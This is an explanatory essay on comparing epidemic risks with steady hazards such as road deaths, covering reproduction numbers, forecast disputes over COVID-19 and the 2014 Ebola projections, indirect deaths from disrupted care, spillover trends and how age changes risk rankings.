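With *R* at 0.8, the first person infects 0.8 others on average, those people infect a total of 0.64 more, and so on, for an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 cases, including the first.

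| *R* | Average cases per introduction |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

For a disease like this, deaths are roughly proportional to the number of spillovers, much as road deaths are roughly proportional to traffic. The lowest rate for MERS-like viruses in Madhav and colleagues' simulations is 60 spillovers a year. With an *R* of 0.8 and a fatality rate of one in three, that would mean about 300 cases and 100 deaths a year. This is close to Kopytoff's figure of 113 deaths from ladder accidents at work, and the comparison is reasonable for this kind of disease.

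*R* also depends on where the outbreak is. In October 2014, Ebola's *R* was about 2 in West Africa, but hospitals in the United States could probably isolate patients quickly enough to keep it below 1. That was a good reason for calm there, unlike the number of deaths from ladders, which had no bearing on *R*.

The reassurance depends on *R* being reliably below 1, and small errors in *R* matter more near that value. If the true figure is 0.9 instead of 0.8, the average number of cases doubles. If it is 1.1, some introductions will grow into large epidemics.

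A few small clusters do not prove that *R* is below 1. Many patients infect nobody, so chains of infection can die out by luck even when *R* is above 1. In a common simple model, where the number of people each patient infects follows a geometric distribution, a single introduction then dies out with probability 1/*R*. If *R* is 1.5, two in three introductions die out. Three in a row would die out about 30% of the time, so three failed introductions are weak evidence of safety. Ten in a row would die out only about 2% of the time. Dozens of failed spillovers, as with MERS, are therefore much better evidence than a low death count from one or two, at least while the virus and the conditions stay the same.

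### Why an uncertain growth rate raises the expected toll

If nobody knows whether a steady hazard kills 50 or 150 people a week, and the two are equally likely, the expected toll is 100 a week because the possible errors cancel out. Errors about how fast a contagious disease spreads don't cancel out, because deaths multiply, so a growth rate above the estimate adds more deaths than one equally far below it removes.

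Take an outbreak that starts with one death in its first week, and suppose that weekly deaths will multiply by either 1.5 or 2.5, with equal probability. The average multiplier is 2, as in the doubling example, which has 512 deaths in week 10. The two possibilities give

1.5⁹ = 38 and 2.5⁹ = 3,815

and their average is 1,927, almost four times 512. Half the time, though, the outbreak kills only 38 people in week 10, and a warning based on the average would then look foolish.

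Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, state the result more generally. If a toll grows as

*X*ₜ = *X*₀*e*^(*rt*)

then errors in the growth rate *r* raise the expected toll and make its tail heavier. They illustrate this by drawing a million growth rates from an exponential distribution, in which very high rates are rare. The rates themselves are well behaved, but the tolls calculated from them follow a power law, and a single enormous value dominates the total.

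Uncertainty about *R*, the average number of people each early case infects, raises the expected number of cases while an outbreak is growing freely. It can lower the expected final toll, because an epidemic eventually runs out of people to infect. In the simplest textbook model, where everyone mixes evenly and nobody changes their behaviour, the share of the population that eventually catches the disease, *z*, satisfies *z* = 1 − *e*^(−*Rz*). This share is 58% when *R* is 1.5, 80% when *R* is 2 and 89% when *R* is 2.5. If *R* is equally likely to be 1.5 or 2.5, the expected share is about 74%, lower than the 80% for a known value of 2.

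When *R* is close to 1, however, uncertainty about it raises the expected share of people infected. In the same model, a disease with an *R* of exactly 1 causes no large epidemic, but one with an *R* of 1.2 infects 31% of the population. If *R* is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2, the expected share is about 16%, even though the average *R* is 1. So Taleb and colleagues' claim is strongest early in an outbreak, and for diseases that may or may not be able to keep spreading.

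### The driving comparison

In the spring of 2020, Ioannidis and two colleagues compared the risk of dying of COVID-19 with the risk of driving. They studied 24 places with many deaths: 11 European countries, Canada and 12 American states. The calculation for people under 65 had three steps:

1. Divide COVID-19 deaths up to 1 May among people under 65 by the number of people of that age. The result ranged from 6 per million in Canada to 249 per million in New York, or 6 to 249 micromorts.
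2. Find how many miles of car travel carry the same risk of death. For New York this was about 32,700 miles.
3. Divide by the number of days since the first COVID-19 death. New York's 49 days give 668 miles a day.

In 17 of the 24 places, the result was between 13 and 101 miles of driving a day. In the other seven (the United Kingdom and six American states), it was between 143 and 668. The study concluded that in many hotbeds the risk was about the same as that of dying in a car accident during a daily commute. It limited the comparison to individuals and to the first wave, and called hospital preparedness essential.

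Taleb and colleagues quote the figure of 13 to 101 miles of driving and object that "car accidents are not contagious, while COVID-19 is". They call the risk from cars additive and the risk from an epidemic multiplicative, so the risk to a group cannot be calculated by scaling up the risk to an individual. They argue that if a thousand more people than usual die, the cause is almost certainly the epidemic and not car crashes. They also assert that the driving figure is wrong even for an individual, but do not identify an error in it.

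The reply is right about the range of possible outcomes, which an individual's average risk does not show. The hypothetical steady and rare hazards from the beginning both expose each person to an average of 20 micromorts a year. But if the steady hazard's deaths are independent, its yearly toll typically varies by only about 32 deaths, while the rare hazard kills either nobody or 100,000 people.

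The claim about scaling is too strong if taken literally, because expected deaths always equal the average individual risk multiplied by the number of people, whether or not the deaths are independent. Contagion means that the actual toll can be further from this expected number, and that a few months of deaths are a less reliable basis for estimating it.

The driving study ran into the second of these problems. A population's risk of dying of an infection is the share of people who catch it multiplied by their risk of death once infected. *Assessing the age specificity of infection fatality rates for COVID-19* gives a fatality rate of 0.23% for infected people aged 45 to 54. An American of that age has about a 0.013% chance of dying in a car crash in a year, so catching the virus was about 18 times as dangerous as a year's exposure to traffic. The population's risk depends on how many people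 catch it:

| Share infected in a year | Yearly COVID-19 risk at ages 45–54 | Compared with car crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.012% | about the same |
| 50% | 0.115% | about nine times as high |

The comparison with driving may therefore have been accurate for the first wave. It gave little guidance about the rest of the year because the share of people infected, unlike the number of miles people drive, can multiply within weeks.

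A person's own risk from an infection leaves out the harm of passing it on. *Helpful Probability Frameworks and Misconceptions*, an essay on the website Policy Punchline, points out that people who ignore the virus because their own risk is low can help spread it to more vulnerable people. A careful driver may also save other people's lives, but avoiding one crash does not prevent a chain of later crashes. Preventing one infection does prevent later infections, an average of four more when *R* is 0.8.

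### The dispute over forecasts

In June 2020, a forecasting institute published essays by Ioannidis and Taleb side by side. According to *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), the organisers asked both to write at the same time, starting from the question of whether forecasting for COVID-19 had failed. The essays grew into the two journal papers.

Ioannidis and colleagues cite many failed forecasts. New York's governor warned that the state might need up to 140,000 hospital beds, but on 10 April it had 18,569 COVID-19 patients in hospital. One model predicted over 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, but 896 people died. Their older examples are more mixed. For the 2009 swine flu, modellers gave a range of 3,100 to 65,000 British deaths, and 457 people died. They also criticise a forecast of up to 150,000 deaths from "mad cow" disease,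 but its lower limit was 50, which they say was close to the real toll. That forecast was not wrong, though its range was too wide to be much use to planners.

Gelman, a statistician who has worked with some of the Imperial College modellers, objected to the habit of treating the top of a range as the forecast, because upper limits are supposed to be too high most of the time.

Taleb and colleagues answer that a forecast can change the behaviour it depends on. If people board up their windows before a hurricane and the damage is small, the warning was not necessarily mistaken. This is a good defence of forecasts made months ahead, but it is weak for the next-day forecasts that Ioannidis and colleagues also tested, because people could hardly have changed the number of deaths overnight. In most American states, each of four models came within 10% of the next day's death count less than a fifth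 of the time, though erratic reporting may explain part of the error.

Later evaluations support Ioannidis on the quality of the forecasts. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* finds that about two-thirds of the models did no better than assuming that case numbers would stay the same. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* covers about 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams, made one to four weeks ahead. The forecasts were least reliable when cases were growing in the large waves, which is when a warning would have been most useful. During those periods, fewer than half of the outcomes fell within the teams' 95% intervals.

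But unreliable forecasts are not a reason to expect a low toll. The experts surveyed in March 2020 guessed too low, and so did Ioannidis, who was quoted on 9 April as expecting fewer than 40,000 American deaths that season. The United States counted 15,455 deaths in a single week later that month. In a section headed "a fool's confession", Ioannidis blames his error on behaving like an expert, reporting delays, a broad definition of COVID-19 deaths and the failure to protect nursing homes. He does not mention there how quickly deaths can multiply.

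Ioannidis and colleagues made a similar mistake in the June version of their paper with a forecast by Ashish Jha of Harvard, who had said on 10 June that American deaths would pass 200,000 in September. They listed this as a failed forecast because daily deaths had fallen to about 600, below the 800 to 1,000 that Jha cited. By August, they had acknowledged in their revised table that daily deaths had risen again. The count passed 200,000 on 22 September.

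The two sides disagree less about point forecasts than their tone suggests. Taleb and colleagues say a single number is useless for forecasting something as variable as a pandemic's toll. Ioannidis and colleagues call this a straw man because serious modellers forecast a whole range of outcomes with probabilities. Gelman agrees with Taleb about single numbers but adds that forecasting the whole range well is very hard.

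They disagree more deeply about whether new data should calm people down. Ioannidis and colleagues accept that planning for extremes makes sense at the start of an outbreak, but argue that it matters less as evidence accumulates. Taleb and colleagues reply that the tail stays the same however much researchers learn about the disease. That may be right about pandemics in general, but Ioannidis and colleagues have the better argument about a particular pandemic, because knowing the fatality rate puts a rough limit on the death toll. If 0.5% of infected people die, a virus that infects each of the world's 7.8 billion people once will kill about 39 million, a far smaller share of the population than the Black Death killed.

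Even with such a limit, deaths could still rise greatly. When Ioannidis and colleagues contrasted COVID-19 with the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed more than 50 million people, governments had reported about 450,000 COVID-19 deaths. The Global Burden of Disease study's estimate for 2020 to 2023 is 18.0 million, 40 times as many. Part of the gap comes from deaths that governments never reported, but most of those 18 million people were still alive in June 2020.

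## How disease control and changing conditions alter the toll

The number of people a hazard kills depends partly on how well people control it. A low death toll alone doesn't show whether the hazard is mild or the effort against it worked.

### Tolls with and without control

In July 2014 a traveller from Liberia brought Ebola to Lagos, Nigeria's most populous city. According to *Ebola in West Africa* (Frieden and Damon, 2015), health workers identified more than 800 contacts and made 19,000 home visits to check them for symptoms. The outbreak ended after 19 further cases. A table of causes of death for Nigeria that year would show almost no deaths from Ebola, but that would not be a good reason to disband the tracing teams.

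Kopytoff's count of one American death from Ebola also reflects some disease control, though some measures mattered more than others. Two nurses caught the virus from the patient who died, and hospitals isolated them before they infected anyone else. Health departments also monitored more than 20,000 travellers from the affected countries. Screeners sent 28 of them for medical evaluation and none had Ebola, so the monitoring probably averted few deaths.

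The toll without control is the observed toll plus the deaths averted. Control also lowers the observed toll of everyday hazards. Seat belts prevent some road deaths, vaccines prevent some measles deaths, and bed nets and drugs prevent some malaria deaths.

Disease control can avert a large part of a disease's toll. In *Malaria morbidity and mortality in Ebola-affected countries caused by decreased health-care capacity*, Walker, White and colleagues (2015) modelled malaria in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. They predicted 31,800 malaria deaths in 2015 if health care recovered from the Ebola epidemic, and 46,400 if it stayed disrupted all year. Both figures have wide uncertainty intervals, but the difference suggests that ordinary malaria care in these three poor countries may avert 14,600 deaths a year, more than the reported toll of the whole two-year Ebola epidemic.

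The observed toll is the right figure for predicting deaths if control continues as before. The toll without control matters when someone proposes to end that control. Comparing an uncontrolled epidemic with a controlled everyday hazard, or the other way round, would be unfair.

Partial control also affects endemic diseases like malaria differently from epidemic ones like Ebola. In Walker and colleagues' model, losing 75% of malaria care causes about 73% as many extra deaths as losing all of it. Deaths rise nearly in proportion to the care lost because treating patients does little to slow the spread of malaria there. For Ebola, partial control can bring the reproduction number below 1, so that the outbreak dies out instead of growing.

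### The CDC's projection for West Africa

By the end of August 2014, WHO had reported 3,685 Ebola cases in West Africa. The following month, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, published a projection for Liberia and Sierra Leone. They worked at the CDC and built their model in a spreadsheet:

1. An infected person incubates the virus for about six days on average and is then infectious for six days, which includes any time before burial.
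2. Patients fall into three groups. Some are in hospitals or Ebola treatment units, some are at home or in a community setting with precautions such as safe burial, and the rest are at home without effective isolation. Only patients in the last group infect more than one other person each, on average.
3. The modellers adjusted the size of each group, its risk of transmission and the number of imported cases until the curve matched the reported cases, which they judged by eye.
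4. They then ran the model forward without any further change.

Cases were doubling about every 20 days. On that trend, the two countries would have about 8,000 reported cases by 30 September and 550,000 by 20 January 2015, an increase of about six doublings.

Many cases never reached the official count. To correct for this, the modellers compared their model's prediction of hospital beds in use with experts' estimates of the actual number, which gave a correction factor of 2.5. This raised the total from 550,000 cases to 1.4 million. Only the smaller figure is comparable with the official tally, because the larger one includes unreported cases.

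| Date | Place | Projected reported cases, no further action | Actual reported cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September 2014 | Liberia | 2,618 | 2,407 |
| 13 September 2014 | Sierra Leone | 1,505 | 1,620 |
| 31 October 2014 | Liberia | about 23,000 | 6,525 |
| 20 January 2015 | Liberia and Sierra Leone | 550,000 | under 28,610 |

The last entry is the final tally for the whole epidemic, including Guinea. *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2017) reports 11,308 deaths. At the same ratio of deaths to cases, 550,000 cases would have meant about 217,000 deaths.

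Meltzer and colleagues projected 550,000 only for a scenario with no new control measures and no change in burials, travel or contact with the sick. They warned that it might be better to project only about three months ahead. They added that the higher projections would "become very unlikely" once help arrived, which governments had already promised.

They also modelled what would happen if the response did arrive. The epidemic would shrink once about 70% of patients were in one of the two safer groups. If the scale-up began on 23 September, new cases would peak at 1,335 a day. Starting a month later would raise the peak to 4,178. Starting two months later would give 10,184 new cases a day by 20 January, with the peak still to come.

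### How much of the gap came from control

Washington and Meltzer (2015), in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, looked at Liberia up to 31 October 2014, when reported cases were about 16,500 below the projection. They refitted the CDC spreadsheet to the newer data, then used it to simulate moving every isolated patient back into the group without isolation, starting on 23 September.

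| Removed from the model | Extra cases by 31 October |
|---|---|
| Treatment units | 2,244 |
| Community care and equivalent precautions | 4,487 |
| Both | 9,097 |

Removing both adds more cases than the two separate effects combined, because without either of them the outbreak doubles faster.

Dividing 9,097 by 16,500 suggests that isolation explains about 55% of the gap, but that share is uncertain. Washington and Meltzer adjusted the share of patients in each group until the modelled curve fitted the reported one, rather than counting the patients. They arrived at 20% in treatment units and 35% in community settings. If cases slowed for some other reason, such as people choosing to avoid the sick, the estimated effect of isolation would include much of that slowdown.

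The refitted model also undermines the original projection. It gives about 15,300 cases by the end of October if nobody was isolated after 23 September, whereas the original gave 23,000 even though it assumed that about 18% of patients were isolated. If the newer model is right, isolation after that date cannot explain at least 7,700 of the missing cases.

Other forecasters made the same error. Chretien, Riley and George (2015), in *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, reviewed 66 modelling studies. Of the 22 forecasts that assumed no additional response, 18 were too high. Forecasts were reasonably accurate a few weeks ahead but got worse after that. Those that included some limit on growth had about 90% less error than the rest.

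Chowell and colleagues think many models used the wrong growth curve for Ebola. Suppose two outbreaks start out much alike, one with 10, 20 and 40 new cases in its first three rounds of infection and the other with 10, 20 and 30. In the tenth round, the first will have 5,120 new cases if it keeps doubling, while the second will have 100 if it keeps adding ten. Within most West African districts, Ebola grew more like the second outbreak. People mainly infected relatives and others close to them, so each cluster soon had few people left to infect. This was hard to see in national totals because the virus kept reaching new districts.

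Guéckédou, the Guinean district where the epidemic probably began, already showed this slower growth by April 2014, before any large-scale intervention. This is good evidence that steady doubling was a poor assumption even without such intervention.

Uekermann, Simonsen and Sneppen (2019) concluded that changes in behaviour and other interventions probably played a major part in ending the Ebola epidemic. In *Exploring the contribution of exposure heterogeneity*, they tested whether it could have ended by itself because a small high-risk group, such as health workers, caught the virus first and left mostly low-risk people. Their model reproduced the national case counts well, but only if people in the high-risk group ran more than 1,000 times the ordinary risk and made up nearly half of all cases. Real health workers ran about 100 times the ordinary risk and accounted for less than a tenth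 of cases. The researchers favour the idea that people became cautious after seeing Ebola in their own community, since local spread often stopped after about 100 days.

The timing also suggests that early caution and local efforts mattered. Uekermann and colleagues estimate that Liberia's reproduction number fell below 1 by about the third week of September, roughly when the CDC published its projection. Responses to the projection can hardly have caused that fall, although they may have helped keep the number low. *The Ebola outbreak, 2013–2016* similarly calls the role of treatment beds controversial, because the United Nations reached its target of two beds per case only in January 2015, after the peak.

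Beds could have saved many people even before the target was met. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine reports a modelling estimate that beds in Sierra Leone prevented 57,000 cases and 40,000 deaths by February 2015, counting unreported cases. The researchers tried to separate the effect of beds from that of safer burials and other changes. If the estimate is right, beds in Sierra Leone alone prevented more than three times the whole epidemic's official death toll.

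Even so, 57,000 is only about 4% of the 1.4 million cases in the CDC's corrected projection. That projection also covered Liberia, where cases were growing faster, so the comparison is rough. But control probably averted tens of thousands of deaths, and the estimates give little support to the hundreds of thousands that the CDC's projection implies. The figure of 550,000 cases is therefore a poor basis for comparing an uncontrolled Ebola epidemic with malaria or road crashes.

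"Without control" could also mean either that no foreign help or new treatment units arrive, or that people don't change their behaviour even as their neighbours die. The CDC projected the second scenario, which was never likely.

### Judging a forecast that people act on

Chowell and colleagues think the dire forecasts probably triggered the strong international response. Frieden and Damon, writing for the CDC, likewise credit the agency's projection with speeding up American and global help. If so, the projection helped lower the final count, and the low count alone doesn't show that the projection was bad.

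Taleb and colleagues suggest reading such forecasts as conditional warnings about what could happen if people don't act. Their example is the June 2020 warning by Anthony Fauci, the American infectious-disease official, that the country could reach 100,000 new COVID-19 cases a day. This is a sensible way to read Fauci's statement and the CDC's, but it would also let a forecaster explain away any error by saying that people heeded the warning.

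The simplest way to test a conditional forecast is to check its first few weeks, before anyone has had time to respond. The CDC's model passed this test, with errors of under 9% about two weeks ahead. But cases took more than two weeks to double, so a model that assumed the wrong kind of growth could also have passed. Growth in places that received little help is a better test of the long-range forecast, and the growth in Guéckédou is evidence against it.

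Another test uses the scenario closest to what people did. Frieden and Damon report that the CDC's scenario with urgent action gave 10,000 to 27,000 cases in Liberia by 21 January 2015, while an estimated 8,500 to 24,000 occurred. The ranges are wide because the number of unreported cases is uncertain. The match is impressive, but they infer from it that the proportion of patients in isolation must have risen roughly as the model assumed. An independent count of isolated patients would have made this a much stronger test.

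Forecasters can also be overconfident. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, warn that some common methods produce large errors and far too much confidence. One such method is fitting a model to the running total of cases. Each week's total includes the cases from all earlier weeks, so treating the totals as separate observations makes the data seem more informative than they are. In Chretien and colleagues' review, models fitted this way gave intervals for the reproduction number that were about 85% narrower than those from weekly counts.

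### Extra deaths from malaria, HIV and tuberculosis

Ebola also killed people who never caught it. Clinics closed, health workers died, and many patients stayed away for fear of infection. Parpia, Ndeffo-Mbah and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Response to 2014–2015 Ebola Outbreak on Deaths from Malaria, HIV/AIDS*, estimated how many more people would have died of three diseases if treatment had fallen by half:

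| Country | Extra deaths from malaria, HIV and tuberculosis | Reported Ebola deaths to 8 March 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Guinea | 6,269 | 2,170 |
| Liberia | 1,535 | 4,162 |
| Sierra Leone | 2,819 | 3,629 |
| Total | 10,623 | 9,961 |

Malaria accounts for 6,818 of the extra deaths, tuberculosis for 2,714 and HIV for 1,091. The malaria figure covers only children under five. The intervals are wide (2,564 to 12,407 for Guinea, for example), and the 50% drop in treatment is an assumption based on reports from the time.

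Measured falls in care varied widely. *Effects of the West Africa Ebola Virus Disease on Health-Care Utilization*, a systematic review, cites a 46% drop in HIV testing at treatment facilities in Guinea and an 80% drop in child malaria admissions at a hospital in Sierra Leone. But health facilities in Guinea saw only 15% fewer fever cases. If treatment for severe malaria fell by a similarly small amount, the estimate of 4,275 extra malaria deaths in Guinea is much too high. Parpia and colleagues estimate 1,425 extra deaths if treatment fell by 10%.

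Walker and colleagues estimated that if malaria care had stopped entirely once Ebola had taken hold, there would have been 10,900 extra malaria deaths in 2014 (interval 5,700 to 21,400). If bed net deliveries had also stopped, about 3,900 more people would have died. Nets wear out and lose their insecticide, so missing a delivery leads to more infections even after clinics reopen.

These deaths make it hard to compare Ebola and malaria as separate causes of death. On Parpia and colleagues' figures, malaria killed about 20,300 young children in the three countries during the epidemic, twice the reported Ebola toll. But if the 6,818 extra malaria deaths count as consequences of Ebola, Ebola's total rises to about 16,800 and malaria's falls to about 13,400, making Ebola the larger of the two.

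An excess-mortality estimate would include the extra deaths, but a table of underlying causes lists them under malaria. An emergency response to one disease could also temporarily lower the toll of another. Walker and colleagues estimated that giving antimalarial drugs to 70% of people in six monthly rounds would cut malaria deaths in 2015 to 21,200, a third fewer than in a normal year, even with health care still disrupted.

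### Whether past rates still apply

How often outbreaks start and how many people each one kills may both be changing, so historical averages may not reflect the current risk.

*Historical trends demonstrate a pattern of increasingly frequent and severe spillover events* (Meadows, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) covers 75 outbreaks between 1963 and 2019 that killed 17,232 people. Each year, the number of outbreaks rose by 4.98% and the number of deaths by 8.7%. If these rates continued, there would be four times as many outbreaks in 2050 as in 2020, and twelve times as many deaths.

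Better detection could produce a trend like this even if nothing else had changed. To limit the problem, Meadows and colleagues left out four kinds of virus:

- those that had caused at least 100 cases a year for five years running, such as Lassa
- those with fewer than 50 recorded deaths in total, which doctors might have missed in earlier decades
- those that insects or ticks carry
- influenza, because countries have greatly expanded their monitoring of it

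This left Ebola and Marburg, the first SARS virus, Nipah and Machupo (a South American virus).

The exclusions reduce the bias but cannot eliminate it. Scientists first identified Ebola in 1976 and Nipah in 1999, so nobody could have recorded earlier outbreaks of either under its own name. World population also grew by about 1.6% a year over the period, so the rise in outbreaks per person was closer to 3.3% a year, which is still a large increase.

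The evidence that outbreaks are becoming deadlier is much weaker. If the West African Ebola epidemic is excluded, deaths rose by 5.13% a year, almost exactly as fast as the number of outbreaks, so deaths per outbreak hardly changed. The projected rise in deaths by 2050 then falls from twelvefold to about 4.5-fold.

The most recent evidence that spillover is increasing is weaker than it looks. *Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Emerging Viral Zoonotic Diseases, 2016–2026* estimates that spillover events rose by 5.3% a year over that decade, with an interval of 2.8% to 7.9%. It presents this as consistent with the earlier trend, but it describes Meadows and colleagues' data as 3,998 events from 1940 to 2021, when they used 75 events from 1963 to 2019. The review also notes that five of WHO's eight declarations of an international health emergency fell in those ten years. But WHO made its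 first declaration in 2009, so the decade covers about 60% of the period since then, and a constant rate would also put about five of the eight declarations in it.

Madhav and colleagues give good reasons to expect more spillovers and faster spread, including deforestation, climate change and air travel. In 2003 one guest at a Hong Kong hotel infected ten others with SARS, and six of them flew on to five countries. Madhav and colleagues also cite a study by Meadows and three colleagues for the rising trend, but all four also worked on their chapter, so the study is not independent support.

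Death rates from epidemics, by contrast, have fallen over the long run. Grilo's averages imply that epidemics killed about 0.3% of the world's population a year from 1500 to 1899, and about a tenth of that share from 1900 to 2023. Part of the fall reflects the end of the epidemics that followed European arrival in the Americas. Sanitation, vaccines and antibiotics probably explain much of the rest. Deaths from the endemic zoonoses that the Global Burden of Disease study lists separately also fell by more than half between 2000 and 2023, according to its 2025 figures.

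Outbreak control can improve quickly too. Frieden and Damon report that rapid isolation and treatment in remote parts of Liberia halved the time it took to control an outbreak and doubled survival rates.

More spillovers and fewer deaths are compatible, because

expected annual deaths = spillovers per year × average deaths per spillover

If spillovers rise by 5% a year for 30 years, they become 4.3 times as frequent. If average deaths per spillover fall by 5% a year over the same period, they drop to 21% of their starting level. Expected deaths are then about 7% lower than at the start.

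Nobody has measured the second factor well, because it depends mostly on rare pandemics. The outbreaks that Meadows and colleagues studied killed an average of about 300 people a year. Even twelve times that number would be 3,600, compared with more than a million road deaths. Their trend could change the comparison only if pandemics are also becoming more frequent. The trend excludes some diseases, including influenza, which causes nearly two-thirds of the expected deaths in Madhav and colleagues' respiratory simulations.

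## How the ranking changes with age, place and individual exposure

Trends in spillover and treatment change the global average risk. One person's risk can differ from that average by a factor of hundreds, and hazards can rank in a different order for that person.

### Two global averages in micromorts

In simulations by Madhav and colleagues, respiratory epidemics kill an average of 3.2 people per 10,000 each year, which is 320 per million, or 320 micromorts per person.

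WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026) puts road deaths in 2025 at 1.16 million. The United Nations (2024) put the world's population at 8.2 billion, so the same calculation for roads is

1.16 million ÷ 8.2 billion = 0.000141, or 141 micromorts

On these figures, epidemics are a little over twice as dangerous as roads. Using the Global Burden of Disease study's higher road toll for 2023 would raise the road figure to about 163, but epidemics would still rank higher.

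The road figure is roughly right for any recent year, since the death rate fell by only 21% between 2011 and 2025. The epidemic figure is wrong for nearly every year:

| Simulated year | Micromorts per person from respiratory epidemics |
|---|---|
| Four years in five | under 0.07 |
| Nine years in ten | under 0.2 |
| One year in 20 | 720 or more |
| One year in 100 | 8,600 or more |
| Average of all years | 320 |

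Only about 2% of simulated years have between 1 and 8 million deaths (roughly 130 to 1,000 micromorts), so very few are close to the average of 320 micromorts. If the simulations are right, that average is still the correct risk for a person chosen at random in a year whose severity isn't yet known.

### COVID-19 and "normal" risk

An average over a whole population can mislead as much as an average over many years. In *Use of “normal” risk to improve understanding of dangers of covid-19*, David Spiegelhalter (2020) compared the risk of dying of COVID-19 with the risk of dying from any cause in an ordinary year. He used the 49,607 deaths in England and Wales between 7 March and 26 June 2020 with COVID-19 mentioned on the death certificate. He estimated normal risk from official life tables, scaled down to 16 weeks, and from the average number of deaths in the same weeks of the previous five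 years.

Among people aged 65 to 74, for example, 7,319 died with COVID-19 over 112 days, a period in which about 26,617 would normally have died of all causes. The COVID-19 deaths equalled 28% of the normal number, so the epidemic exposed this group to about 31 extra days of normal risk (28% of 112).

| Age | COVID-19 deaths | Micromorts over the 16 weeks | Extra days of normal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
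| 5–14 | 3 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 25–34 | 128 | 16 | 11 |
| 45–54 | 1,283 | 158 | 22 |
| 65–74 | 7,319 | 1,240 | 31 |
| 90 and over | 10,790 | 20,400 | 36 |
| All ages | 49,607 | 839 | 35 |

The risk rose by about 13% with each year of age, so it doubled every five to six years, while normal risk doubles about every seven. Above the age of 45, the two rise at similar rates, so the last column changes little.

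The average risk of 839 micromorts describes very few people. About 70% of the population was under 55, and every age group under 55 had less than a fifth of that risk. The average in days describes people over 55 better, but it hides how much their risk varied with age. A person over 90 had about 16 times the risk of a person aged 65 to 74, yet their risks are almost the same in days because so many people over 90 die in any year.

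Spiegelhalter also looked at the risk to people who had caught the virus. Early estimates from Imperial College London suggested that infection carried about the same risk of death as a normal year. Some readers took this to mean that the virus did not raise their risk at all, as if the COVID-19 deaths were among those that would have happened anyway. But the risk came on top of the normal one. If each risk is *p* and the two are independent, the chance of dying of one or the other is

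1 − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p* − *p*²

For a small *p* this is almost exactly double, but the risk cannot double for very frail people. Someone with a 60% chance of dying within the year would have an 84% chance after infection.

By July 2020, newer estimates showed the risk of death from infection rising more steeply with age. Infection seemed to add rather more than a year's normal risk of death for people over 55, and less than a year's for younger people.

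People also confuse the risk of catching a disease and dying of it with the risk of dying once ill. The Winton Centre's *COVID*, an earlier version of Spiegelhalter's analysis, gives an example from May 2020. Official statistics showed that people from ethnic minorities were about twice as likely to catch the virus and die. A BBC news programme reported that they were 90% more likely to die if they became seriously ill, which the statistics did not support.

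Even the figure for a person's own age group may be too high for that person. Spiegelhalter describes these figures as average risks but "not the risks of the average person". More than 90% of those who died already had some medical condition. If a tenth of an age group is chronically ill and runs a risk of 1,000 micromorts, while the rest run a risk of 10, the group's average is 109 micromorts, more than ten times the risk most of its members run.

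### Which ages the simulated epidemics affect

Madhav and colleagues break down their average by age:

| Age | Deaths per 10,000 people of that age a year | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 5.0 | 66,000 |
| 1–9 | 1.6 | 200,000 |
| 10–19 | 0.89 | 110,000 |
| 20–39 | 3.0 | 710,000 |
| 40–59 | 3.0 | 530,000 |
| 60–79 | 6.9 | 620,000 |
| 80 and over | 15 | 220,000 |

The death rate is highest among people over 80, but the largest number of deaths is among people aged 20 to 39. The younger group's rate is only a fifth as high, but the figures imply that the group has about 2.4 billion people, compared with roughly 150 million over 80. A doctor can use the death rates to see which patients are in most danger, while the number of deaths is more useful for estimating how many workers or parents a pandemic would kill.

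The rates for ages 20 to 59 are close to the global average of 3.2, so if age is the only factor considered, the average fits about half the world quite well. But it combines pandemics that kill mainly the old with others that also kill many young adults. In the simulations, about 44% of deaths are among people under 40, whereas in Spiegelhalter's data for England and Wales, people under 45 accounted for about 1% of COVID-19 deaths. The population there is older than the world's, but that can explain only part of the gap. If future pandemics mostly resemble COVID-19, the simulated risk to young adults is much too high.

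Age may also reverse the ranking of epidemics and road crashes. Road injuries are the leading cause of death between the ages of 5 and 29, according to WHO. The simulated epidemic risk at ages 10 to 19 is 89 micromorts a year, well below the average road risk of 141 for people of all ages. This comparison is only suggestive, because teenagers' own road risk could be lower than 141.

The simulated yearly rate of haemorrhagic fevers, such as Ebola, barely varies with age. In sub-Saharan Africa, it is between 0.15 and 0.17 per 10,000 in every age group.

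### One ranking by deaths and by years of life

When two hazards kill people of different ages, counting years of life lost can reverse their order. Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, quotes weights from the Global Burden of Disease study, in which a death at 20 costs about 69 years of life and a death at 80 about 13. Take an invented epidemic whose victims are all 20 and an invented steady hazard whose victims are all 80:

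| | Deaths | Age at death | Years lost per death | Total years lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | 2,000 | 20 | 69 | 138,000 |
| Steady hazard | 5,000 | 80 | 13 | 65,000 |

The steady hazard kills two and a half times as many people as the epidemic, but the epidemic takes more than twice as many years of life. One death at 20 accounts for as many lost years of life as 5.3 deaths at 80, so the steady hazard would have to kill about 10,600 people to equal the years lost in the epidemic.

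Differences in age at death came close to reversing the ranking of pandemic and seasonal influenza in 2009. *Preliminary Estimates of Mortality and Years of Life Lost* (Viboud, Miller and colleagues, 2010) cites a CDC estimate of about 12,000 American deaths from the pandemic, compared with about 36,000 from seasonal influenza in an average winter. But the average age at death was 37 in the pandemic and 76 in an ordinary season. The paper's own estimates for the pandemic are 7,500 to 44,100 deaths and 334,000 to 1.97 million years of life lost. A typical season of the more severe H3N2 type falls in the lower part of the range for years lost, so the pandemic may have taken more years of life than such a season, but the range is too wide to be sure.

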